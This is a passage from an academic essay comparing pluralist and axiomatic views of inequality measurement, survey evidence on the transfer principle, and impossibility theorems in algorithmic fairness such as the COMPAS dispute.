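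Sen is therefore a pluralist who still accepts formal methods, as long as they don't force a complete ranking. Gallie explains why a dispute over a contested concept might never end and yet be rational. In his imaginary championship, a fine performance by the team that relies on speed might win over a wavering supporter of another team. More committed supporters stay loyal, but they can see that the performance counts for something, and may start to expect more of their own side. An argument can likewise have force for people it doesn't convert. The example of the bully might have this kind of force for someone who had always measured inequality by the Gini coefficient.

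Gallie hoped that people who recognized a concept as essentially contested would treat rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism. He admitted that they might instead give up on persuasion and turn to force. The disputes he describes are between parties who each have a settled use of the word, whereas Temkin thinks the same person can be drawn to all three judgements. Letting each party use its own formula would therefore not solve Temkin's problem.

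### Combining the strands

One could reply to pluralists that an index can have several components. If inequality has twelve aspects, we could score each one and take a weighted sum.

Suppose we score each of the three judgements about the sequence between 0 and 1, with 1 − p for "better and better", p for "worse and worse", and 4p(1 − p) for "worse, then better". With equal weights, the first two scores add up to 1 in every world, so they don't affect the ranking, and the middle world is the worst. If we give "worse and worse" twice the weight of each of the others, the worst point moves to 625 people. If we give it five times their weight, the last world becomes the worst. The combined formula's answer therefore depends heavily on the weights.

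Pluralists can reply that nobody has a principled way to choose these weights, or the scales used to measure the aspects before weighting them. A deeper objection is Temkin's claim that many of the aspects seem to rest on contrary views. If people should compare themselves with the average, perhaps they shouldn't also compare themselves with the best-off person. A weighted sum might then be a sensible hedge for someone unsure which view is right, but it wouldn't measure inequality on either view.

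Axioms work better within a single strand. Cowell and Ebert start from complaints against the best-off person and assume, among other things, that the index is continuous, that it falls when anyone but the richest gains, that doubling all incomes doubles it, and that it is translation invariant. Their axioms lead to a single family:

T(x) = [Σₖ wₖ(xₙ − xₖ)^e]^(1/e)

Here xₙ is the highest income, and the sum covers everyone else. The weights wₖ add up to 1, and a high value of e gives more importance to the largest complaints. The paper also derives a partial ordering, which adds up complaints from the poorest person upwards. The running totals are 6, 7 and 8 for A, and 7, 14 and 20 for B, so B is more unequal at every step. This ordering ranks A and B where Lorenz dominance does not, but only for people who already accept the best-off person as the comparison. The paper derives no rule for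 choosing between comparisons, and it sketches separate families of measures for comparisons with the average and with everyone better off.

We could instead accept only the rankings on which all the strands agree, as in Sen's intersection method. This yields some rankings, since none of the nine complaint methods makes C worse than A or B. But it ranks no pair of worlds in the sequence, because one contrary judgement, however slight the difference, is enough to prevent a ranking. Temkin's *Equality, priority or what?* (2003) responds to the economist Bertil Tungodden's views on this approach.

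A more promising compromise is to allow a range of weights. If the weight on "worse and worse" can be anything from half to double the other two, every permitted weighting makes the middle world worse than the first or the last. This fits Temkin's own practice. He says the middle world is almost certainly worse than the last once we take every plausible aspect into account. He must therefore think the strands can be combined at least roughly, which would be hard to do if they simply contradicted each other.

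### Having to decide anyway

The other reply is that people who refuse to choose a formula still have to act. If a program has to pick A or B, critics can say that its choice in effect ranks them.

Pluralists answer that a choice can be justified without a verdict on which option is more equal. An official might choose B because the poorest person gets 3 instead of 1, a reason that doesn't depend on which option is more equal. Gallie accepts that life often forces people to take a side, and he thinks they can do so more or less rationally even when no general principle shows which side is right.

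This is convincing for a single decision, but less so for thousands. Consistent choices will look as though they came from a formula, while inconsistent ones may rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Pluralists can accept a working formula for repeated decisions, provided that people can revise it and don't take it to define equality. But they must also explain when to revise it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an official who overrides the formula is responding to an aspect of equality it neglects or just dislikes the result.

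Disagreement alone doesn't show that pluralists are right, because people disagree about plenty of questions that have one answer. The strongest evidence against pluralism would be a formula whose rankings informed people kept accepting in new cases, including cases chosen to bring out the rival judgements. Even this might not refute Gallie's version, since he holds that new circumstances may always reopen the dispute. Temkin's is easier to test because he names the aspects and says where they should conflict, and surveys can check whether people's judgements divide there.

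## Do people accept the axioms?

If people reject one of a characterization theorem's axioms, the theorem gives them no reason to use its formula. Surveys can test whether people accept the axioms, just as they can for Temkin's list of aspects. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested several of the axioms on 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. The students had some training in economics but had not taken a course on measuring inequality.

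### Asking in numbers and in words

The questionnaire tested each axiom with numerical examples and then with a general description. For the principle of transfers, students compared (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), where the person with 7 has given 1 to the person with 4. Only 35 percent called the second list less unequal, while 42 percent called it more unequal and 22 percent saw no difference. When the question described such a transfer in words, 60 percent agreed that inequality had fallen. Another 24 percent said nobody could tell, because the relative position of the other people had changed too.

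In *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, Jancewicz repeated the study with about 130 Polish students and then interviewed ten of them about their reasons. The table gives the percentage of students whose answers fit each axiom. For each of the two invariance axioms, a student's answers about doubling all incomes and about adding a fixed sum to each income both had to fit the axiom.

| Axiom | 1992, numerical | 1992, verbal | Poland, numerical | Poland, verbal |
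|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population principle | 58 | 66 | 51 | 60 |
| Decomposability | 57 | 40 | 51 | 27 |
| Principle of transfers | 35 | 60 | 38 | 55 |
| Scale invariance | 37 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Translation invariance | 17 | 17 | 26 | 20 |

The numerical test of decomposability is weaker than it looks. Students compared (4, 8, 9) with (5, 6, 10), then compared them again with two incomes of 7 added to each list. Decomposability requires the same answer both times, and 57 percent gave it, but someone choosing at random among the three possible answers would do so a third of the time. The two lists are also mirror images around 7, so the Gini coefficient rates them as equally unequal in both comparisons and passes the test, even though it isn't decomposable. In the verbal version, 45 percent said that nobody could know which of two merged societies was more unequal without seeing the exact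 incomes, which is correct for anyone who measures inequality by the Gini coefficient.

Most students accepted the population principle. Temkin thinks that copying a population makes its inequality worse, but most of the students who rejected the principle thought the opposite. Of the 1992 students, 31 percent thought (5, 5, 8, 8, 10, 10) less unequal than (5, 8, 10), and only 10 percent thought it more unequal. Polish students who also thought the larger group less unequal explained that everyone in it has somebody in the same position, so nobody is alone.

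In a survey at five German universities, 61 percent of respondents rejected the population principle and 72 percent rejected the principle of transfers. Only 41 percent accepted scale invariance. Anonymity had the most support, though less than the researchers had expected.

### Who gets left behind

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) use a small example to explain why a sensible person might reject a transfer from rich to poor. Four people, A, B, C and D, have incomes of (1, 2, 5, 6), and C gives one unit to B, leaving (1, 3, 4, 6). B and C are now closer together, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.32 to 0.29. But A, the poorest, received nothing and is now 2 behind B instead of 1, while D, the richest, gave nothing and is now 2 ahead of C instead of 1. In Temkin's terms, A's total complaint against everyone better off is still 10, and C's has risen from 1 to 2.

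Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes proposed three weaker principles that avoid this. Each one counts a transfer as reducing inequality only if people share it in a certain way:

- **Sharing among the poor.** When someone receives an amount, everyone poorer receives the same amount.
- **Sharing among the rich.** When someone gives an amount, everyone richer gives the same amount.
- **Sharing on both sides.** The transfer meets both conditions.

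In the example, A and B could each receive half a unit while C and D each gave half a unit. The distribution would then be (1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5). One unit is still transferred in total, but A stays 1 behind B and D stays 1 ahead of C. The Gini coefficient falls further, to 0.25.

The weaker principles greatly change which formulas are allowed. In a formula that weights incomes by rank, the standard principle requires the weight to fall, or at least not rise, at every step from poorest to richest. If transfers have to be shared among people on both the giving and receiving sides, the average weight of any group at the bottom only has to be at least as high as that of any group at the top. The weights in between can rise and fall.

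For a formula that adds up a separate term for each person, as Atkinson's welfare function does, the weaker principles have the same effect as the full transfer principle. A transfer from the richest person to the poorest always meets both sharing conditions, because nobody is richer than the giver or poorer than the recipient. An additive formula that satisfies the weaker principles must therefore rank every such transfer as an improvement. Its ranking depends only on the incomes of the two people, so it must rank the same transfer as an improvement even when other people are poorer or richer than both of them. Someone who accepts the transfer in one case and rejects it in the other can't use Atkinson's index or any member of the generalized entropy family, and has also rejected decomposability.

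### A representative sample

Almost all the early evidence came from students. In January 2021, Aymeric and Magdalou paid 1,028 people about €2 each to complete an online questionnaire. The sample matched the French population closely in gender, age, employment and income, but people with only primary education made up 3 percent of it, compared with 22 percent nationally.

Respondents imagined five people who were identical apart from their incomes. In each of 40 questions, one person gave one unit to someone poorer, and respondents said whether the distribution was less unequal before or after the transfer. They were told to answer "equivalent" if they thought the two were equally unequal or if they couldn't decide. Four test questions compared an unequal distribution with one in which everyone had 10.

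The answers agreed with the principle of transfers in 38 percent of comparisons, contradicted it in 20 percent, and were "equivalent" in the other 42 percent. Only 448 people answered all four test questions correctly, and 205 got all four wrong. Among the 448, 52 percent of answers agreed with the principle.

| Transfer | Less unequal, all respondents | Less unequal, passed all tests | More unequal, passed all tests | Equivalent, passed all tests |
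|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 45% | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Someone else to poorest | 42% | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| Richest to someone else | 38% | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Neither richest nor poorest involved | 32% | 39% | 18% | 42% |

The paper classifies transfers from richest to poorest as shared on both sides. In these questions, though, one person always gave to one other, so a transfer from richest to poorest counts as shared only because there was nobody else to include. The introduction puts approval of these transfers in the full sample at 62 percent, but the table of results puts it at 45 percent.

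Such a transfer also narrows a wider gap. In (2, 6, 10, 14, 18), the richest and poorest are 16 apart, while the transfers that leave both of them out are between people only 4 or 8 apart. Some respondents may have answered "equivalent" because the change looked too small to matter. Comparing transfers to the poorest with transfers from the richest is fairer, because in this distribution the gaps are the same for both. Of those who passed the tests, 58 percent accepted transfers to the poorest and 48 percent accepted transfers from the richest, so people seem to mind more when a transfer leaves out the poorest person than when it spares the richest.

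A second set of questions described the sharing conditions in words. Among the 451 people who found these questions clear, 57 percent agreed that a transfer to a poorer person always reduces inequality, and 35 percent disagreed. With sharing on both sides, 69 percent agreed and 19 percent disagreed. This is better evidence for the weaker principles, although most of these people still accepted the standard one.

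The same pattern appears in five studies of students that Aymeric and Magdalou compare, with samples of 134 to 653. The students judged changes to the distribution (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). Depending on the study, 54 to 80 percent thought that a transfer from the person with 30 to the person with 2 reduced inequality, but only 33 to 58 percent thought so when the person with 9 gave to the person with 5. Between 10 and 26 percent always gave the answer that the principle of transfers requires.

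### The median respondent and the Gini coefficient

Aymeric and Magdalou used the answers of the 448 people who passed the tests to estimate how much weight each person gave to each income. A formula that weights incomes by rank fitted better than one of Atkinson's kind for about 70 percent of these respondents. They also estimated a version in which the weights follow a curve with one parameter, η, which equals 2 for the Gini coefficient. The median estimate of η was 2.04 with one algorithm and 2.23 with the other, but with both, a quarter of respondents were below 1.5 and a quarter were above 5.

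They then dropped the assumption of a simple curve and estimated it point by point. The median at each point gives the following weights.

| Weights | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Median, quasi-Newton algorithm | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Median, simulated annealing | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

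The weights match the Gini coefficient's closely for the poorest and richest people and less closely in between. The median weights estimated by simulated annealing violate the principle of transfers. Someone with those weights would think inequality rises when the second-richest person gives money to the third- or fourth-richest.

A median can also match a formula that few individuals would accept. The Gini coefficient satisfies the principle of transfers, but only 10 percent of respondents had weights that did, or 36 percent with the other algorithm. About 76 percent had weights that satisfied the weaker principle with sharing on both sides. A statistical office could call the Gini coefficient a reasonable compromise among French views of inequality, but it could not say that most French people think about inequality in that way.

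The published version, *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2025), makes weaker claims. In its abstract, up to 50 percent of respondents reject standard transfers, down from 60 percent in the earlier abstract, and the median respondent's preferences fit the Gini coefficient "well" instead of "almost perfectly". The earlier 60 percent must include people who answered "equivalent", since far fewer respondents disagreed outright.

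### Were the respondents confused?

Many respondents were confused. A fifth of the French sample failed to recognize perfect equality as less unequal in all four tests. Polish students told Jancewicz that they sometimes answered "the same" when they meant "I don't know". In the numerical question about transfers, most of the interviewees hadn't noticed that a transfer had taken place.

Confusion can also bias the results in one direction. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) surveyed 2,068 people in Britain about the value of raising someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. Estimated inequality aversion was 0.61 among people who said the questions made complete sense, but −0.10, or almost no concern about inequality, among the 21 percent who said the questions made no sense. If confusion has the same effect in the studies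 of transfers, their full samples understate support for the principle of transfers.

But people who agree with an axiom in words may be confused too. In *Inferring Social Preferences over Income Distributions through Axioms*, Hey and Pasca (2009) asked 105 participants in Italy which of ten principles they accepted. One participant's choices then decided how €150 was divided among ten people. Five of the principles favoured equality and the other five were their opposites. Participants accepted about five on average, and many accepted both the Lorenz principle and its reverse. Some accepted the Lorenz principle but not the principle of transfers, although the two are equivalent. So the 60 percent who endorsed the principle of transfers in words in 1992 may not be a better guide to what people believe than the 35 percent whose answers to numerical questions followed it.

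Confusion doesn't explain everything. In three of the questions from 1992, students compared (5, 5, 5, 10), (5, 5, 10, 10) and (5, 10, 10, 10) in pairs, a small version of Temkin's sequence. Of the 27 possible sets of answers, 14 are inconsistent, so students answering at random would be inconsistent about half the time. Only 11 percent were. In France, support for transfers from richest to poorest was 46 percent among the least educated and 71 percent in the education group most in favour, as we would expect if schooling helped people follow the questions. Support for transfers that leave out both the richest and the poorest varied much less with education.

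### A different concept or a weaker axiom

Some respondents may understand the questions but mean something else by inequality. Polish interviewees liked the even steps in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and thought that (1, 5, 6, 10, 13) spoiled them. The French results fit this, since transfers that left out the richest and poorest had 32 percent support when the initial incomes were evenly spaced and 41 to 43 percent otherwise. However, the evenly spaced distribution always came first in the questionnaire, so practice may account for the difference.

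Weakening the principle of transfers might capture people's view if they object only to leaving the poorest behind, but it would not if they care about regular spacing. One interviewee told Jancewicz that moving money to poorer people seemed fair "except in the case here", which sounds more like accepting a principle with exceptions than having a different idea of inequality.

Weakening the axiom would be consistent with the field's founding work. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, point out that Pigou and Dalton's early work allowed several versions of the principle. Researchers settled on one of them after 1970, and Amiel and Cowell argue that it may be inappropriate given how people perceive inequality. The drawback of a weaker axiom is that it admits more indices, which will agree on fewer rankings. Aymeric and Magdalou cite a 2025 draft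 by Chateauneuf, Moyes and Magdalou, titled "No one left behind", that proposes an alternative to the Lorenz criterion.

### Can public opinion refute an axiom?

An economist could accept all these findings and keep the axiom, because it is a claim about how we should judge inequality, and a majority can be wrong about that. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, agree that majority support doesn't make a view of justice acceptable, but they still take the surveys seriously. One reason they give is that in a democracy, a policy based on principles that most people reject is unlikely to last, so even someone who thinks the public is mistaken needs to know what it believes.

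Their other reason comes from Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Philosophers and economists usually supply the judgements themselves. Schokkaert and Tarroux worry that the judgements of highly educated professors with incomes in the top tenth may be biased, and suggest including other people's. On this view, a survey can't refute an axiom by itself, but a widespread and stable objection is a reason to re-examine it.

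The case for listening to the public is stronger when the axiom is meant to define "inequality". Suppose a government announces that inequality has fallen because people in the middle have given money to people slightly poorer, while the poorest got nothing. If most listeners don't call that a fall in inequality, the announcement will mislead them, however good the moral case for the index. The government could avoid this by saying that the Gini coefficient has fallen, but then it would need a separate argument for why that matters.

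Defenders of an axiom often reply that people would accept it if they thought about it properly. We can test this. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, recruited 2,295 Britons and assigned each of them one of five principles to endorse or not. Participants then made eight choices between ways of distributing money among strangers. Some people's choices broke a principle they had endorsed. The researchers showed half of these people the conflict and let them change the choice, give up the principle, do both or do neither.

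When their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, most people gave up the principle. In earlier experiments of this kind, on axioms of individual choice, people had usually corrected their choices instead. The exception was a close relative of the principle of transfers, under which moving money from richer to poorer people is an improvement whenever none is lost. Only a minority of those who had endorsed it gave it up. This is the best evidence that support for the principle of transfers survives reflection, but participants were choosing which distribution they preferred, not which was less unequal. They could prefer (1, 3, 4, 6) to (1, 2, 5, 6) because B needs the money more than C, and still deny that it is less unequal.

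### A study that would separate the readings

A better study would combine this method with questions about inequality itself, and would keep the size of the transfer and the gap constant. Respondents could judge three changes, each of which moves one unit in total among five people with a mean income of 8:

1. (6, 8, 8, 8, 10) becomes (7, 8, 8, 8, 9).
2. (2, 6, 8, 10, 14) becomes (2, 7, 8, 9, 14).
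3. (2, 6, 8, 10, 14) becomes (2.5, 6.5, 8, 9.5, 13.5).

In both 1 and 2, someone with 10 gives one unit to someone with 6, and the mean log deviation falls by the same amount. The only difference is that 2 also has a poorer person who gets nothing and a richer person who gives nothing. In 3, the two poorest people share the gain and the two richest share the loss.

The questionnaire should offer "equally unequal" and "I can't decide" as separate answers, vary the order of the questions, and repeat some of them a week later. It should then show respondents any conflict between their answers and the principles they endorsed, with a short argument for each side. It could also offer the opposite of each principle, as Andersson and colleagues did, to check whether people are just agreeing with the researchers.

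People who were confused would give different answers a week later, or would change their answers to fit the principle of transfers once they saw the conflict. People with a different concept of inequality would keep their answers and reject the principle, and some would reject even the third change. If respondents consistently accepted the first and third changes but rejected the second after hearing both arguments, that would support one of the weaker principles. It would also count against every additive formula, since no additive formula is consistent with accepting the first change and rejecting the second.

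## Do fairness-metric conflicts repeat the inequality findings?

Algorithms predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime, and researchers have proposed many formulas for judging whether such predictions are fair to different groups. The four-fifths rule compares only the rates at which an employer selects people from each group. Most other criteria compare the predictions with what happened afterwards.

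Suppose a court labels each defendant high risk or low risk, and later finds out who committed another crime. A group's base rate is the fraction of its members who reoffend. Three other rates describe how well the labels worked:

- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the fraction of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the fraction of people who don't reoffend but had a high-risk label.
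- **False negative rate (FNR), or miss rate:** the fraction of reoffenders who had a low-risk label.

Many algorithms give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The score is calibrated if 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Calibration within groups requires this to hold in each group separately.

### The COMPAS dispute

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a risk tool made by the company Northpointe, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It relies on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and friends' criminal behaviour, but not race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled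 high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to be labelled low-risk.

Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated within each group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked these claims on 6,150 defendants from the same data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its predictive value was the same for both groups at any high-risk cutoff of 4 or more on the ten-point scale. But both error rates differed between the groups across the whole range of cutoffs, so both sides' figures were correct.

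The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that either side could appeal to "treat like cases alike." The principle could mean that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

The problem is older than machine learning. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

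### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's theorem follows from counting people. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains np reoffenders, and the high-risk label catches np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the n(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

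If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, any difference in their false positive rates depends only on p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. When the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows two groups of 300 people, both with a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 150 | 60 |
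| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 105 | 42 |
| People who don't reoffend | 150 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 70 | 28 |
| False positive rate | 0.467 | 0.117 |

Chouldechova also calculates how this affects people when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label adds 100 days in custody, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 47 extra days in one group and 12 in the other.

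In the COMPAS data, the recidivism rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the two groups had had equal predictive values and equal miss rates, the false positive rate would have been 63 percent higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because Black defendants had a lower miss rate.

The court could equalize the error rates instead. If the miss rate were 0.3 and the false positive rate 0.2 in both groups of 300, a high-risk label would be right 78 percent of the time in the group with the higher base rate, but only 47 percent of the time in the other. A judge who knew this would have reason to take the label less seriously for the group with the lower base rate.

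Under the identity, the metrics don't conflict if base rates are equal or if the predictive value is 1. In the second case, neither group has any false positives, even if the high-risk label misses some reoffenders. If we also require a low-risk label to be equally reliable in both groups, the second case avoids the conflict only when the high-risk label misses no reoffenders. Miconi (2017), in *The Impossibility of "Fairness"*, extends the result by sorting a broad range of measures into three sets. When base rates differ, equalizing the measures in one set makes those in the other two differ, unless the predictor is infallible or trivial.

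Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require calibration within groups, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. The average score of a whole group is then px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate p, so

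y = [p/(1 − p)] · (1 − x)

Two groups with different base rates have different values of p/(1 − p). The equation can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that any score that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two special cases.

### Disagreeing about the target

Fairness-metric conflicts parallel the inequality findings. "Fair", like "unequal", covers several conditions that sound similar but aren't equivalent. Both conflicts also disappear in special cases, for inequality when two Lorenz curves don't cross and for fairness when two groups have equal base rates.

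But the conflicts between inequality indices are milder. All the standard indices are zero when everyone has the same income. A program that could divide 20 units among four people in any way would give each of them 5, whichever index it minimized. The choice of index matters only if something prevents equality, as when the program can choose only between A = (1, 6, 6, 7) and B = (3, 3, 4, 10).

Even if a program could choose any possible score, someone would still have to decide which fairness criterion it should satisfy. It could give everyone in both groups the same score, which makes the average score for reoffenders equal across groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. Or it could give each group calibrated scores. If base rates differ and perfect prediction is impossible, no score satisfies both criteria. So there is no best score when we rank scores by how far they depart from each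 criterion, whereas there is a best way to divide a fixed total when we rank divisions by Lorenz dominance.

For calibration and the conditions on average scores, perfect prediction plays the same role as equality. It satisfies all of them, and they conflict only because it is out of reach. But when base rates differ, a perfect predictor violates statistical parity, which requires the algorithm to predict reoffending at the same rate in both groups. Even among the other criteria, a score can fully satisfy one while violating another, whereas a distribution that one standard inequality index rates as perfectly equal is perfectly equal on all of them.

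Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on what is achievable. Sahlgren's *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* identifies three disagreements underlying the conflicting assessments of whether fair prediction is feasible. A 2025 reply, *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, argues that feasibility has an important but limited role in judging fairness.

Better prediction reduces the conflict if we measure the absolute gap between the false positive rates, but not if we measure the relative gap. Measuring inequality involves the same choice. If the predictive value in the table rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the miss rate stays at 0.3, the false positive rates fall to 0.078 and 0.019. The difference between them shrinks from 0.35 to 0.06, but one is still four times the other, and this ratio is the same at any predictive value below 1.

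### Are older impossibility results closer?

Some impossibility theorems in economics resemble the fairness theorems more than the disagreement between indices does. For example, a continuous index can satisfy two attractive conditions, scale invariance and translation invariance, only by giving every distribution the same number, which makes it useless. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that two attractive fairness conditions have a similar effect. If base rates differ, and a score has the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and separately among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, then the score carries no information about who will reoffend.

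The two theorems concern different things. The invariance axioms are requirements on the index used to measure inequality, and they conflict whatever the incomes are, whereas fairness criteria are requirements on the algorithm being judged, and they conflict only when the groups differ. Once an economist has chosen one invariance axiom, the index can satisfy it for any country. *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution* (Le Breton and Trannoy, 1987) contains a theorem about merging experts' inequality rankings, which is less closely related because it concerns how to combine several people's judgements.

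A conflict between equality and people's preferences has more in common with the fairness theorems. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, combine the principle of transfers with the Pareto principle, under which one allocation is better than another if everyone prefers it. The two principles are compatible when there is a single good, such as income. Many of the results for one good also hold for several goods if everyone has the same preferences, but the principles conflict when preferences differ even slightly.

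With several goods, we need to decide who counts as richer. Fleurbaey and Trannoy count a transfer as equalizing only if the giver starts with at least as much of every good as the recipient, and more of at least one, and still has at least as much of every good afterwards.

An example with two people shows the conflict. Ann thinks one unit of tea is worth three units of coffee, and Bob thinks one unit of coffee is worth three of tea. The values in the table record only how each person ranks the allocations, so we don't have to compare Ann's numbers with Bob's. The total amounts of tea and coffee can vary between allocations.

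| Allocation | Ann's tea and coffee | Bob's tea and coffee | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 and 10 | 1 and 7 | 28 | 22 |
| Q | 4 and 9 | 3 and 8 | 21 | 27 |
| R | 7 and 1 | 10 and 6 | 22 | 28 |
| S | 8 and 3 | 9 and 4 | 27 | 21 |

In P, Ann has more of both goods than Bob. Giving him 2 units of tea and 1 of coffee leads to Q, in which she still has more of both, so Q is better than P. Both people prefer R to Q, so R is better than Q. In R, Bob has more of both goods, and giving Ann 1 unit of tea and 2 of coffee leads to S, so S is better than R. But both people prefer P to S, so P is better than S. These comparisons form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can respect both principles.

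Like the conflict in the fairness theorems, this one arises from differences between the people concerned and vanishes when those differences do. But the two principles here, like inequality indices, can allow the same best state and still conflict over how to rank the others. Suppose we have 10 units of tea and 10 of coffee, and give Ann all the tea and Bob all the coffee. If no other division would suit them both better, this one violates neither principle, since neither person has more of everything. With fairness criteria, often no score that anyone can actually produce satisfies them all.

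A later proposal, *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*, avoids the conflict by using a ranking of individual well-being, instead of amounts of goods, to decide who is better off. In the example, at most one of the two transfers could then leave the giver at least as well off as the recipient, so the cycle disappears. But someone has to judge whether Ann's life with her tea is better than Bob's with his coffee.

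### Which criteria does fairness require?

If fairness doesn't require all these criteria, their conflict may not matter much. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that anyone who calls the conflict a trade-off assumes that both sides capture something important, and argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

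Hedden looks for an algorithm that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions. For simplicity, Hedden assumes that the frequency of heads exactly matches the labelled chances.

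| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a chance of 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a chance of 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when the coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| False negative rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.6 |
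| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |

The algorithm is calibrated in both rooms but violates the other ten criteria, even though the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues prove only that equal base rates make their three conditions achievable together. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would achieve them here, but it would discard all the information in the labels. The second room has more errors because its coins are harder to predict.

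Hedden allows that a violation of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness, for instance because it may reveal that an algorithm relies on a proxy for race. His conclusion also applies only to predictions, not to what people do with them. A court could use fair predictions unjustly, and he suggests that the remedy may then be to change the court's decisions or the background conditions of society instead of the algorithm.

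One counterexample can show that fairness doesn't always require a criterion, but the criterion may still matter in cases like COMPAS. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) note that we can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times, whereas a court estimates a defendant's risk from what other people did. They argue that people have a right, though not an absolute one, to be treated as individuals. Predictions based on other people's behaviour go against this right, so they may have to meet further conditions, such as equal error rates, to be fair.

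Hedden partly answers this by also considering a version with real behaviour, such as reoffending or defaulting on a loan. If we sent people to two rooms at random and the error rates happened to differ, nobody would have been treated unfairly because of their room. But this version assumes that each person's score equals their true probability, and Viganò and colleagues doubt that we can establish this from other people's data. Random assignment also makes a large gap between two big rooms very unlikely, whereas the gaps between racial groups are systematic. Hedden himself says that race, unlike a room, influences people's behaviour and circumstances and has been a basis of oppression.

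Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes defenders' claim that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have a score of 0.5, and half of each group reoffend. The score is calibrated by race at that value. But if 70 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women reoffend, the same score means something different for men and women. A judge can't tell from calibration by race whether to apply the 50 percent rate for Black defendants or the 30 percent rate for women to a particular Black woman.

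Hu adds that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, since we can always group together the people an imperfect predictor was wrong about. Nobody could identify that group in advance, so a defender of calibration could reasonably exclude it. But excluding it doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the judge can see both race and sex.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other views of what fairness requires. Benjamin Eva thinks that differences between groups' average scores should match differences between their base rates. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask whether the people using an algorithm care equally about each group, and treat group differences in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that they don't. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group if its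 users could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Ben Green and Lily Hu doubt that the theorems show anything general about fairness. They say that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

The debate has therefore shifted from mathematics to ethics, much as the debate over inequality indices did after economists worked out the consequences of each axiom. A designer who accepts Hedden's view can disregard the conflict, but must first defend that view.

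### New impossibility results

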